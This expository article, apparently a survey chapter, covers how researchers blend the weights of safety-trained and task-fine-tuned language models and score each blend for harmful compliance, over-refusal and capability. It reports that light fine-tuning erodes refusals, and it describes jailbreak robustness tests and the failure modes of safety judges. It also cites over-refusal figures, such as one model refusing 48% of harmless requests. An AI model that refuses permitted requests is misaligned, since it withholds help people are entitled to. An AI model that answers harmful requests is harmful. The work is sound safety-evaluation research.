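# Measuring safety–capability Pareto frontiers along weight interpolation paths

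## Blending two models and the trade-off it exposes

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through dozens of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next word. The multipliers are called weights. There are billions of them, and they hold everything the model has learned, including grammar, chemistry, and the tendency to refuse to help build a bomb. Weight interpolation makes a new model by averaging each weight in one model with the corresponding weight in another. By varying the proportions, researchers can create a series of models that runs from one original to the other, then test each model and plot its safety against its capability.

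The two models usually differ by some fine-tuning. A developer takes a finished model and trains it further on a narrower set of examples, say doctors' replies to patients, or harmful requests paired with refusals. Each training step shifts the weights a little so that the example answers become more probable. The result has the same layers and the same number of weights as before, many of them slightly changed. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the change a name: the task vector, τ = θ1 − θ0, where θ0 stands for all the weights before fine-tuning and θ1 for all of them after. A blend of the two models is then

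$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1 = \theta_0 + \lambda\tau$$

with the mixing coefficient λ somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a model had only three weights, (0.50, −1.20, 0.30) before fine-tuning and (0.70, −1.00, 0.30) after. At λ = 0.25 the blend keeps three quarters of the first and takes one quarter of the second, which gives (0.55, −1.15, 0.30). Real blends repeat this a few billion times. Building and testing models at several values of λ is a sweep.

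Papers use different conventions for which model sits at λ = 0 and which at λ = 1. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, put the safety-trained model at 0 and the version later fine-tuned on a task at 1. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) puts the raw pre-trained model at 0 and the aligned one at 1. A blend at λ = 0.8 is therefore mostly the less guarded model in the first paper and mostly the more guarded one in the second.

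### Why averaging works at all

There is no obvious reason why averaging the weights of two working networks should produce another working network. For example, a toy network might have one input, x, and two internal units. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight and outputs the product if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the two. With weights 1 and −1, the network computes the absolute value of x. It does the same with weights −1 and 1, since the units have only swapped weights. Averaging the two networks makes both weights 0, so the output is 0 for every input.

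Networks trained separately differ in this way and in others. Averaging all their layers typically gives accuracy no better than that of a network with random weights (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021, *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*). Reordering the units first can help. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a 2022 conjecture that independently trained networks, once their units are suitably reordered, lie in a single region of low loss (the error that training tries to reduce).

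Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly don't need the shuffling. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained some image classifiers from a shared set of pre-trained weights and others from scratch, then tested models along the straight line between the two members of each pair. Performance held up between two fine-tuned classifiers, but between two trained from scratch there was a barrier, a stretch of the line where performance fell sharply. The fine-tuned pairs were also much closer together, with a distance between their weights of 193, against 815 for the pairs from scratch, for models trained on a set of ordinary photographs. They describe the fine-tuned models as sharing a basin, a region of low loss that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

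The "common origin" has to be a trained model, because in that experiment the barrier appeared between the from-scratch models even when both had started from the same random weights. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) studied how much training is needed. It trained two copies of a network on differently ordered data and measured the height of the error barrier on the line between them. Two networks are "linearly mode connected" when that height is about zero. Early in training, standard vision models reach the point after which their copies stay connected, according to the account of this work in *Model Merging* (2026). A language model that has finished pre-training is presumably well past that point.

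A shared origin makes a usable path between two models likely but doesn't guarantee one. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found large barriers between some pairs of text classifiers that had been through ordinary fine-tuning. The classifiers fell into clusters that matched different strategies for solving the task, and were connected within clusters but not between them. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports that a large learning rate (bigger steps in training) can also break the straight path between a model and its fine-tuned version. These experiments measured loss or accuracy on a task, so whether a model halfway along the line still refuses harmful requests has to be tested separately.

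### The price on either side

We look between the endpoints because each of them tends to have a flaw. For example, fine-tuning a model to teach it new skills can make it less safe, even when nobody intends that. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports what happened when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat were fine-tuned on Alpaca, a harmless collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests that drew a response of the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

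Fine-tuning on very little data can make a model much less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they used LoRA, which confines the change in the weights to a small number of directions, the rate was 2.4% with the same 100 examples but 44.8% with 5,000. Readers of a sweep need to know which kind of fine-tuning produced the endpoint, because blending can restore little safety if the endpoint lost little.

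Safety training can also reduce a model's capabilities, a loss known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces its study to Askell and colleagues in 2021. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues measured a large alignment tax for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The team trained the model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with flat refusals. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, and average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The ordinary model from which s1.1-32B was built had scored 40.8%, so the safety training removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added.

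Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as max(0, J(θ0) − J(θ)), where J is reasoning performance, θ0 the model before safety training and θ the model after. For Huang's flat refusals, the tax is about 31 points. Sun and colleagues nearly eliminated it by training on safety and reasoning data together and removing the part of each safety update that conflicted with reasoning. Average capability fell by 0.7 points on a model with 7 billion weights and rose by 0.5 on one with 14 billion. The tax looks more like a property of particular training recipes than a general law, which weakens the case for blending when a developer can use the better recipe.

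Farn and colleagues note that the data that made the original model safe is rarely public, and that substitutes written by other models tend to be worse. The merge itself requires only the two models' weights, and *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* adds that it needs no training or graphics processor. In experiments on code generation, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found that interpolating between two checkpoints reproduced a trade-off that had otherwise taken a whole family of separate training runs to trace. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) found that merged models usefully covered the range between helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not reliably match a model trained directly for the target balance.

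Researchers run a sweep hoping that the two behaviours change at different rates. The result is interesting when a blend regains most of the refusals and keeps most of the skill. If moving halfway back to the safe model restored half the lost safety and removed half the gained skill, the blends would offer only a proportional trade-off between the two.

### Three things to score

The first axis is harmful compliance. Testers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests, and a judge, either a classifier or another language model, labels each response. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share it labels unsafe. In the notation of Guo and colleagues,

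$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)) = \text{unsafe}\right]$$

where H is the set of requests and π_θ(·|x) the model's response to request x. Lower is safer. The word "attack" misleads slightly, since many of these tests involve no trickery: Farn and colleagues simply ask for the harmful thing. Definitions also vary in strictness. Qi and colleagues had their judge grade responses from 1 to 5 and counted only the fives.

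A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the second axis measures the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. Testers usually pick harmless requests that look alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. One version of Sun's model scored 99 out of 100 on safety but refused 48% of the harmless requests across three such test sets. Adding harmless examples to its training reduced the refusals to 22% but also lowered its safety score by three points.

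Capability, the third axis, is performance on tasks unrelated to safety. The term covers two quantities, and a blend can do well on one and badly on the other. The first is the skill that fine-tuning was supposed to add, which Farn's work measures as the score on the new task, such as medical answers or code. The second is the general ability that fine-tuning can erode. In Guo's experiment, fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%.

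### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

With several scores per model there is usually no single best model, but some can still be ruled out. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measured axis and better on at least one. The models that no other measured model dominates form the Pareto frontier. Four reasoning models that Sun and colleagues compared, each with its own kind of safety training, show how this works on two axes:

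| Model | Harmless requests refused (lower is better) | Safety score (higher is better) | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | 2% | 59 | Yes |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94 | Yes |
| R1-Act | 49% | 79 | No |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97 | Yes |

STAR-1 dominates R1-Act because it is safer and refuses fewer harmless requests, so on these two scores there is no reason to choose R1-Act. The choice among the other three depends on how many refusals of harmless requests a developer will accept in exchange for more safety.

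Sun's own model, in the version trained with harmless examples, is at 22% and 96. It dominates STAR-1, so adding it removes STAR-1 from the frontier. RealSafe-R1 stays on because it scores one point higher on safety, although it refuses three times as many harmless requests. The frontier therefore depends on which models are measured and which axes are used. If R1-Act turned out to be better at mathematics than the rest, adding mathematics as a third axis would put it back on the frontier.

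Being on the Pareto frontier can be a weak distinction. Huang and colleagues report results for four related models: an ordinary model, a reasoning model and two safety-trained versions of the reasoning model. From least to most accurate, they average 32.5, 40.8, 56.3 and 63.4%, and their rates of harmful answers rise in the same order, at 0.8, 16.7, 30.8 and 60.4%. No model is both more accurate and less harmful than another, so all four are on the frontier, including the safety-trained version that lost about half of the reasoning model's accuracy.

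### Where the practice came from

Optimisation researchers have averaged model parameters for decades. Using the technique to balance two behaviours of a large neural network owes much to Wortsman and colleagues, who worked with CLIP, an image model that classifies pictures by matching them to captions. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, made it better at ImageNet but worse at sketches and unusual renderings of the same objects. Blending the original and fine-tuned models raised accuracy on the unusual images by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. Wortsman and colleagues varied the mixing coefficient from 0 to 1 and recommended 0.5 when there is no better information for choosing it. *Model soups* (2022) extended the idea to averages of many fine-tuned models, which often beat the best single model and take no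 more compute to run.

Later that year, Ilharco and colleagues treated the difference between two models' weights as a vector that could be added or subtracted. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while the model's fit to ordinary encyclopedia text barely worsened. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the result depended on the vector's direction. In the formula above, this subtraction corresponds to a negative λ, which moves the weights past the original model and away from the toxic one.

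Lin, Lin and colleagues brought the method to language-model alignment in 2023 with *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They averaged models from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards answers people prefer, and plotted the results as a Pareto front. Farn and colleagues then used attack success rate as one of the axes, which gave the safety–capability sweep its present form.

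A plot of that kind appears to show the available compromises between safety and capability. Anyone using it to choose a blend first needs to settle what the scores in a sweep measure, which harms they miss, and which models trained by other means the blend should have to beat.

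## Building the path and choosing which coefficients to test

Before scoring any blended models, researchers have to choose the models at the ends of the path, a method for combining their weights, and the proportions to test.

### Four kinds of path

Farn and colleagues interpolate between an aligned model, θ_A, and a version of it with further training on a task. Every blend has the form θ_A + λτ_task, so recovering safety means giving up some of the task training. Interpolation can also connect a model to a version with extra safety training. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, interpolated from an instruction-tuned model to its safety-tuned version. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) interpolates between a base model and an adversarially trained copy (one trained on deliberate attacks).

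*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* takes a longer path, from the pre-trained Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models to their developers' instruction-tuned versions. Here τ contains everything the models learned after pre-training, including how to follow an instruction and when to refuse one. A model partway along the path has lost some of both abilities. Harmful-answer rates near the pre-trained end are hard to interpret, because a model there may continue the text of a question instead of answering it.

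Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, wanted a vector for safety alone. They rejected the difference between a pre-trained and an aligned model because it mixes safety with helpfulness, and damaged a model on purpose instead. They took 100 harmful questions that a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat had answered unsafely, trained the original aligned model to answer them, and subtracted the damaged weights, θ_harm, from the aligned ones. Their method, RESTA, adds a multiple of the result to a model that has lost safety in fine-tuning:

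$$\theta(\gamma)=\theta_{\text{task}}+\gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}},\qquad \delta_{\text{safe}}=\theta_A-\theta_{\text{harm}}$$

With γ = 0.5, the average share of harmful answers to the 550 test questions fell from 33.6% to 13.2% across five models fine-tuned with LoRA, and task scores fell by about 2.4% in relative terms. The 100 training questions came from the same 550, which exaggerates the improvement, but the rate also fell on a separate set of questions, from 18.2% to 5.9%.

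Since θ_task is θ_A + τ_task, RESTA's blend is θ_A + τ_task + γδ_safe. Farn's path recovers safety by shrinking the task vector, whereas RESTA keeps the full task vector and adds a scaled safety vector. The drawback is that only the γ = 0 end of RESTA's path is a trained model, so there is no known model to check the blend against at γ = 1. Later methods modify the safety vector before adding it. *LSSF* (2026) keeps only the part that a few directions can capture, on the argument that the rest suppresses general ability, and *EnchTable* (2025) rescales the vector to limit its interference with the task.

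The remaining kind of path starts from a shared base and adds one vector for a domain and another for safety:

$$\theta(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda_1\tau_{\text{domain}}+\lambda_2\tau_{\text{safe}}$$

With two free coefficients, the formula describes a plane of models. If the coefficients must add up to 1, the base model cancels out and the formula becomes a weighted average of the two fine-tuned models. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of the multilingual model Aya 23 on general data and another on safety data, then merged the two.

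### Combining the weights

Linear averaging follows a straight line. SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc:

$$\theta(\lambda)=\frac{\theta_0\sin\big((1-\lambda)\Omega\big)+\theta_1\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

Ω is the angle between the two models' weights, treating each model as one very long vector. At an angle of 90° and λ = 0.5, each model is multiplied by 0.71, compared with 0.5 in linear interpolation. As the angle shrinks, the two multipliers approach the linear values of 1 − λ and λ, because the sine of a small angle is almost the angle itself.

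Models fine-tuned from the same original have nearly parallel weight vectors. *MAP* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight fine-tuned versions of a CLIP image model with the original, and the changes added up to 1.1% to 1.7% of the total size of the weights. Changes that small suggest an angle of around one degree. At one degree and λ = 0.25, SLERP multiplies the models by 0.75002 and 0.25001, while linear interpolation multiplies them by 0.75 and 0.25.

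Results from Aakanksha and colleagues seem to contradict this. When they merged supervised fine-tuned models, SLERP cut harmful outputs by 58% relative to the base model and linear averaging by 49%, while linear averaging did better on general quality. But they let the proportions vary from layer to layer for every method except linear averaging, so the gap probably reflects those different proportions more than SLERP's arc.

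TIES and DARE edit the task vectors before combining them. TIES discards the smallest changes, then averages, for each weight, only the changes whose sign matches the majority. If three models changed a weight by +0.20, +0.10 and −0.06, linear averaging gives +0.08 and TIES gives +0.15. DARE sets a random share p of the changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p), which keeps the expected total the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried DARE with p = 0.3 on the task vector before adding the safety vector. DARE-TIES applies DARE first and then TIES.

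TIES and DARE both complicate a sweep over λ. If TIES discards half the changes, then λ = 1 produces a trimmed copy of the fine-tuned model, so a plot should show the real endpoints separately. With DARE, a second random draw gives a slightly different path, so a bump between neighbouring points may come from the draw.

The coefficient can also vary with depth, so that each layer l has its own λ_l and a single number no longer identifies the blend. Aakanksha and colleagues specify a few ratios and fill in the layers between them. With ratios of 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, the first layer comes from one model, the last comes from the other, and the middle is an even mixture. Lin and colleagues also vary the proportions by layer, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers.

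### Why 0.5 in one paper is not 0.5 in another

| Path | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 0.5 | Coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farn and colleagues | Safety-trained model | Even average | Task-tuned model |
| Jain and colleagues | Instruction-tuned model | Even average | Safety-tuned model |
| *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* | Pre-trained model | Near-even average | Instruction-tuned model |
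| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Task-tuned model | Task-tuned model plus half the safety vector | Task-tuned model plus the whole safety vector |

Symbols add to the confusion. Bhardwaj and colleagues use λ for the unknown amount of safety that fine-tuning removed, and γ for the amount they put back. The repair is exact when γ equals λ and overshoots when γ is larger. Aakanksha and colleagues use 0 to mean all of Model 1 when they introduce SLERP, but all of Model 2 when they explain how the ratios vary between layers.

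Two papers can use the same formula but have task vectors of different lengths. If one safety vector points the same way as another but is twice as long, a coefficient of 0.5 on the first gives the same weight change as a coefficient of 1 on the second. A merging rule called MetaGPT allows for length by making each model's coefficient proportional to the squared length of its task vector. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) merged eight fine-tuned models this way. Compared with a plain average of all eight, this raised the mean score over five domains from 50.1 to 62.4 on Gemma-2-9B and from 43.3 to 47.1 on Llama-3.1-8B.

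*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) controls for length by scaling the added models to a common size before mixing them in. Under ordinary interpolation, which omits this scaling, a 10% share of one strongly aligned partner had a large effect, removing both behaviours under study, including misalignment.

### Going past the endpoints

The formula allows λ to exceed 1. Jain and colleagues reasoned that if the safety vector mainly affects how a model treats unsafe requests, adding more of it should strengthen refusal without changing other behaviour. They worked mostly with small models trained on an artificial language. Extending the path beyond λ = 1 made models trained with their weakest safety-training method considerably more robust to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and preserved performance on safe inputs.

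Larger models tolerate less rescaling of the mixture coefficients. Jeong and colleagues took one good mixture for each of two models and multiplied its coefficients by a scale s, so that they summed to s instead of 1. The Llama mixture was 70% instruction-tuned model and 30% safety-tuned model. They measured safety as the percentage of harmful requests refused.

| Scale s | Gemma maths | Gemma safety | Llama maths | Llama coding | Llama safety |
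|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 71.6 | 84.1 | 74.5 | 57.2 | 81.2 |
| 1.5 | 65.0 | 91.9 | 79.2 | 55.4 | 76.6 |
| 2.0 | 49.4 | 94.7 | 77.1 | 0.4 | 73.4 |
| 2.5 | 37.1 | 97.2 | 50.4 | 0.4 | 79.4 |
| 3.0 | 31.5 | 98.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 81.6 |
| 3.5 | 19.1 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.6 |

Gemma's mathematics score falls fairly smoothly as its refusals increase. Llama's coding score drops from 55.4 to 0.4 in a single step while its mathematics is still fine, so the cause may be as narrow as a change in how it formats code. By s = 3.5 the Llama blend can do neither mathematics nor coding, but its safety score is close to where it started, so the safety score alone would not show that the model had stopped working.

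Whether to let the coefficients add up to more than 1 depends on the model. Jeong and colleagues ran the same 36-evaluation search with and without the requirement that the coefficients sum to 1. On benchmarks not used in the search, the requirement raised Gemma's average by 4.3 to 10.8 points and lowered Llama's by 1.0 to 2.9.

### How long the endpoints trained

Each endpoint is a checkpoint from a training run, so stopping training earlier or later moves the whole path. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models on five domains, including safety. They saved checkpoints at durations ranging from a quarter of the optimal training time, defined as the time with the lowest error on held-out data, to five times the optimum. Then they merged the five domain models at each duration and measured refusals on HarmBench, a standard set of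 harmful requests.

For the largest model, with 4 billion weights, a simple average of models trained to the optimum refused 25.5% of the requests, compared with 6.0% after five times the training. With TIES, the refusal rate rose from 53.5% at the optimum to 68.5% at three times the training, then fell to 64.0% at five times. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that overtraining fills the task vectors with small, conflicting changes, which TIES discards and averaging keeps. The error barrier on the straight line between pairs of models also grew with training but stayed moderate.

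The safety model had only a fifth of the weight in the simple average, so these refusal rates are weak evidence about a two-model path. But they give reason to doubt any general ranking of merging methods, because the gap between averaging and TIES more than doubled when only training time changed.

### How many points to test

Aakanksha and colleagues tested weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. With a weight of 0.3 on the safety model, a linear blend already reduced harm more than a model trained on mixed safety and general data. They tested nothing between 0 and 0.3, so their results can't show whether 0.1 would have been enough. The same grid wouldn't show where the change happened for the partner that removed two behaviours at a 10% share, because all of the change would fall between the first two points.

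The ends of the range need checking too. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* searches between 0 and 0.5 for the largest share of the adversarially trained model that keeps accuracy on a common-sense test within 0.05 of the base model's. The result was 0.2 for one base model, 0.3 for another, and 0.5 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Because 0.5 is the top of the range, a larger share might also have passed.

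For two models of moderate size, a finer grid takes little compute. Jeong and colleagues tested 21 blends on five benchmarks in about three hours on a single H100 GPU. That many points cover a path from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. With larger models, which need more compute, or paid judges, which add expense, it makes sense to start with a coarse grid and add points where neighbouring scores differ most. If the attack success rate is 10% at λ = 0.5 and 55% at 0.75, three more tests, each halving the interval that contains the jump, narrow that interval to a width of about 0.03. This approach still misses a dip or spike between two points with similar scores.

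### SLIM: fitting a curve to a few measurements

Grids fail when there are many models. Eight coefficients that add up to 1, in steps of 0.1, allow 19,448 mixtures. SLIM, short for simplex-lattice interpolation merging, replaces most of the measurements with a formula. Jeong and colleagues measure each of T models alone and each pair mixed half and half, which takes T(T+1)/2 evaluations, or 36 for eight models. With M_k for the score of model k and M_ij for the score of the even mixture of i and j, exactly one quadratic passes through all the measurements:

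$$\widehat{M}(\lambda)=\sum_k \lambda_k M_k+4\sum_{i<j}\lambda_i\lambda_j\left(M_{ij}-\frac{M_i+M_j}{2}\right)$$

The first sum averages the models' own scores, weighted by their shares of the mixture. The second applies a correction for each pair of models, based on how far their 50/50 mixture scored above or below the average of their two scores. A numerical optimiser then searches for the mixture with the highest predicted score, which takes under two seconds and requires no further testing.

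To check the predictions, Jeong and colleagues measured 150 new mixtures of all eight models. For the average over five domains, the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.94 on Gemma and 0.96 on Llama (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The average error was 1.9 points on Gemma and 1.1 on Llama. The choice of points helped. When the same kind of quadratic was fitted to 36 random mixtures of Gemma models, the error was 33.6 points with ordinary least squares and 2.9 with a method that discourages extreme fits. With 60 random mixtures, however, the random fit was more accurate on Gemma than the fit to the chosen points.

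Single domains are less predictable. For mathematics on Gemma, the rank correlation was −0.24, so the formula ordered the mixtures slightly worse than chance. The mixtures were hard to rank because the middle half of the measured scores lay within 5.0 points of each other and the average error was 4.9. A scoring fault may also have contributed. One mathematics model scored only 5.8 because it wrote its answers in a format the scorer couldn't read, and that false value was included in the fit. But Llama had the same fault and a correlation of 0.85, so the fault can't be the whole explanation.

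Safety is different. The correlations were high, 0.94 on Gemma and 0.95 on Llama, but the average errors were 9.2 and 4.4 points. The formula can indicate which of two mixtures is probably safer and still be far off about how safe either one is. At the mixture SLIM chose for Gemma, the formula predicted a safety score of 96.0, but the measured score was 84.4. Some overestimation is expected because searching for the highest prediction tends to select mixtures whose scores the formula overestimates. The choice of mixture also depends on how heavily the average counts safety.

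With two models, SLIM needs three measurements: the endpoints, M₀ and M₁, and the even blend, M½. Grouped by measurement, the formula becomes

$$\widehat{M}(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)(1-2\lambda)M_0+\lambda(2\lambda-1)M_1+4\lambda(1-\lambda)M_{1/2}$$

Suppose the safety-trained model is at λ = 0 with an attack success rate of 2%, the task-tuned model is at λ = 1 with 60%, and the even blend has 10%. At λ = 0.75 the three terms are −0.25, 22.5 and 7.5, which gives a prediction of 29.75%. At λ = 0.25 they are 0.75, −7.5 and 7.5, which gives 0.75%.

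Suppose the true rate instead rises slowly to 12% at λ = 0.55, jumps to 55% at λ = 0.6, and then rises slowly to 60%. All three measurements are the same as before, so the curve is also the same, and it predicts 16.6% at λ = 0.6. A developer willing to accept 20% would use the curve to choose λ = 0.64 and deploy a model that gives harmful answers more than half the time.

Llama's coding scores show the same failure with real data, although SLIM was not designed for this range of scales. A quadratic through the scores at s = 1, 2 and 3 gives 21.8 at s = 1.5, where the measured score was 55.4, and an impossible −6.9 at s = 2.5. SLIM does apply to the 28 straight lines between pairs of models, and Jeong and colleagues measured two extra points on each. The average error was 1.7 points for Gemma and 1.4 for Llama, and the largest errors were 8.1 and 4.3. These errors are for an average over five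 domains, which reduces a sharp drop in one domain to a fifth of its size.

### MAP: one curve for each task

SLIM looks for one good mixture. MAP, the method of Li and colleagues, estimates a whole Pareto frontier, which requires a separate prediction for each axis. For N task vectors with coefficients c, it fits to each task n

$$\widetilde{M}_n(c)=e_n+b_n^{\top}c+\tfrac{1}{2}\,c^{\top}A_n c$$

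The coefficients don't have to add up to 1, so each quadratic has (N+1)(N+2)/2 unknowns. That makes six for two vectors and 45 for eight, compared with three and 36 in SLIM. For scores with a fixed range, such as accuracy, MAP passes the quadratic through an S-shaped function that keeps predictions inside the range. The search algorithm NSGA-III then tries many thousands of coefficient combinations on the formulas, which takes almost no compute, and keeps those that no other combination dominates.

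With two image-classification tasks, MAP used 30 evaluations and direct search used 200. Li and colleagues compared the two frontiers point by point, and MAP's frontier had the higher accuracy in 49.8% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. With eight tasks, MAP used 250 evaluations, and its formulas explained 87% of the variation in scores, compared with 95% for two tasks.

Jeong and colleagues tested MAP on their language models, and SLIM with 36 evaluations beat MAP with 45 in all four comparisons. The test was hard for MAP because its 45 unknowns require at least 45 evaluations, and because the comparison used the average score, which MAP is not designed for. With 135 evaluations, MAP scored 60.4 on Llama, compared with 56.6 for SLIM.

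The case for a quadratic assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so scores should vary smoothly. The partner that removed two behaviours at a 10% share gives reason to doubt this for safety, because it shows that a small change in weights can have a large effect. Li and colleagues built and tested ten models from their predicted two-task frontier and found them close to the prediction. Every point reported in a safety–capability sweep needs the same check, since an error like SLIM's 9 points on Gemma's safety score is large enough to move a blend on or off the frontier.

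## Scoring harmful compliance at each coefficient

Researchers run the same safety test on every model in a sweep, and how they run it can change the attack success rate more than changing λ does.

### One measurement from start to finish

Farn and colleagues blended Llama-3-8B-Instruct (λ = 0) with versions fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors (λ = 1), at λ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They tested safety with 850 harmful requests, 520 from a set called AdvBench and 330 from one called HEx-PHI. They used greedy decoding, which means that the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so a repeated request should draw the same answer. A classifier called WildGuard then read each request with its answer and gave three yes-or-no verdicts: whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was a refusal, and whether the answer was harmful. Only the last verdict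 enters the rate:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{R_{\text{yes}}}{R_{\text{total}}-R_{\text{miss}}}$$

R_yes is the number of answers labelled harmful, R_total is the total number of answers, and R_miss is the number for which the program could not read a verdict in WildGuard's output. R_miss was usually below five, which has little effect on the rate. If 33 of 330 answers are harmful, excluding four unreadable verdicts raises the rate from 10.0% to 10.1%. A badly damaged blend might produce text that leads to unreadable verdicts more often, so it is useful to report R_miss at each λ.

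Greedy decoding makes blends easy to compare, but it produces only one answer per request. Chatbots usually choose at random among the likely continuations, so a user who repeats a request can get a different answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B with an ordinary amount of randomness. None of their three judges found a harmful answer when the model answered each request once, but when it answered each 100 times, even the judge with the lowest count found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

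Small risks add up in this way. If each answer independently has a probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

which is about 60% for p = 0.01 and K = 90. Two blends that both score 0% under greedy decoding could therefore present quite different risks to someone who keeps asking.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that changing the length limit on answers could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens. A sweep needs the same limit, decoding method and system prompt at every λ, or some of the variation along the curve will come from these settings rather than from λ.

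### Which harmful requests to use

AdvBench is popular but repetitive. A language model wrote its 520 requests, and Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. A blend that answered only those 24 would score 4.6% for harmful compliance. Nguyen's 50 requests came from a subset that other researchers had selected to avoid duplicates.

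HEx-PHI has 30 requests in each of 11 prohibited categories, so no single topic dominates. When Farn and colleagues used SLERP to combine the medical models with the original, the blends gave harmful answers to 5.8% of AdvBench requests and 24.3% of HEx-PHI requests, with WildGuard as the judge for both. Because results for the same models can differ this much between prompt sets, an ASR is not much use without the name of its prompt set.

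HarmBench contains 400 text requests: 200 are plain requests like those in AdvBench, 100 come with a passage of background material, and 100 ask for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. Another 110 requests involve images, which a text-only sweep leaves out. The background passages make the requests more specific. One of HarmBench's creators spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to each of 20 requests from several sets, and found answers to 50% of the AdvBench sample and none of the HarmBench sample with background passages. Models also complied with requests that had background passages more often than with plain ones.

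The copyright requests are less obviously relevant to a safety–capability sweep, but they make up a quarter of the set, so changing how a judge scores them can move the overall ASR by up to 25 points.

### Judges and their agreement with people

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, which counts an answer as harmful if it contains none of them. Other judges are language models, some trained for the task, such as WildGuard, Meta's Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier. Mazeika and colleagues compared several judges' labels with human labels, then tested the judges on three kinds of answer that are hard to label: a refusal followed by the harmful material, a harmless paragraph on another subject, and harmful material that did not match the request. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

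| Judge | Agreement with people | Refuses, then complies | Harmless paragraph | Harmful but off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 69.9 | 45.2 | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| Llama Guard (original version) | 66.9 | 50.8 | 99.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 with a grading prompt | 88.4 | 89.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 |
| HarmBench classifier | 93.2 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 93.4 |

Phrase matching checks only for refusals, so it tends to count harmless paragraphs as compliance and answers that refuse and then comply as refusals. The HarmBench classifier does well throughout the comparison, though its makers trained it to follow the same definition of harm that the human labellers used. The comparison did not include WildGuard, which Farn and colleagues chose because GPT-4 would have cost more. They warn that WildGuard performs poorly on complex instructions and produces both false positives and false negatives.

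Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If 90% of the answers are safe, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that labels everything safe gets 0.

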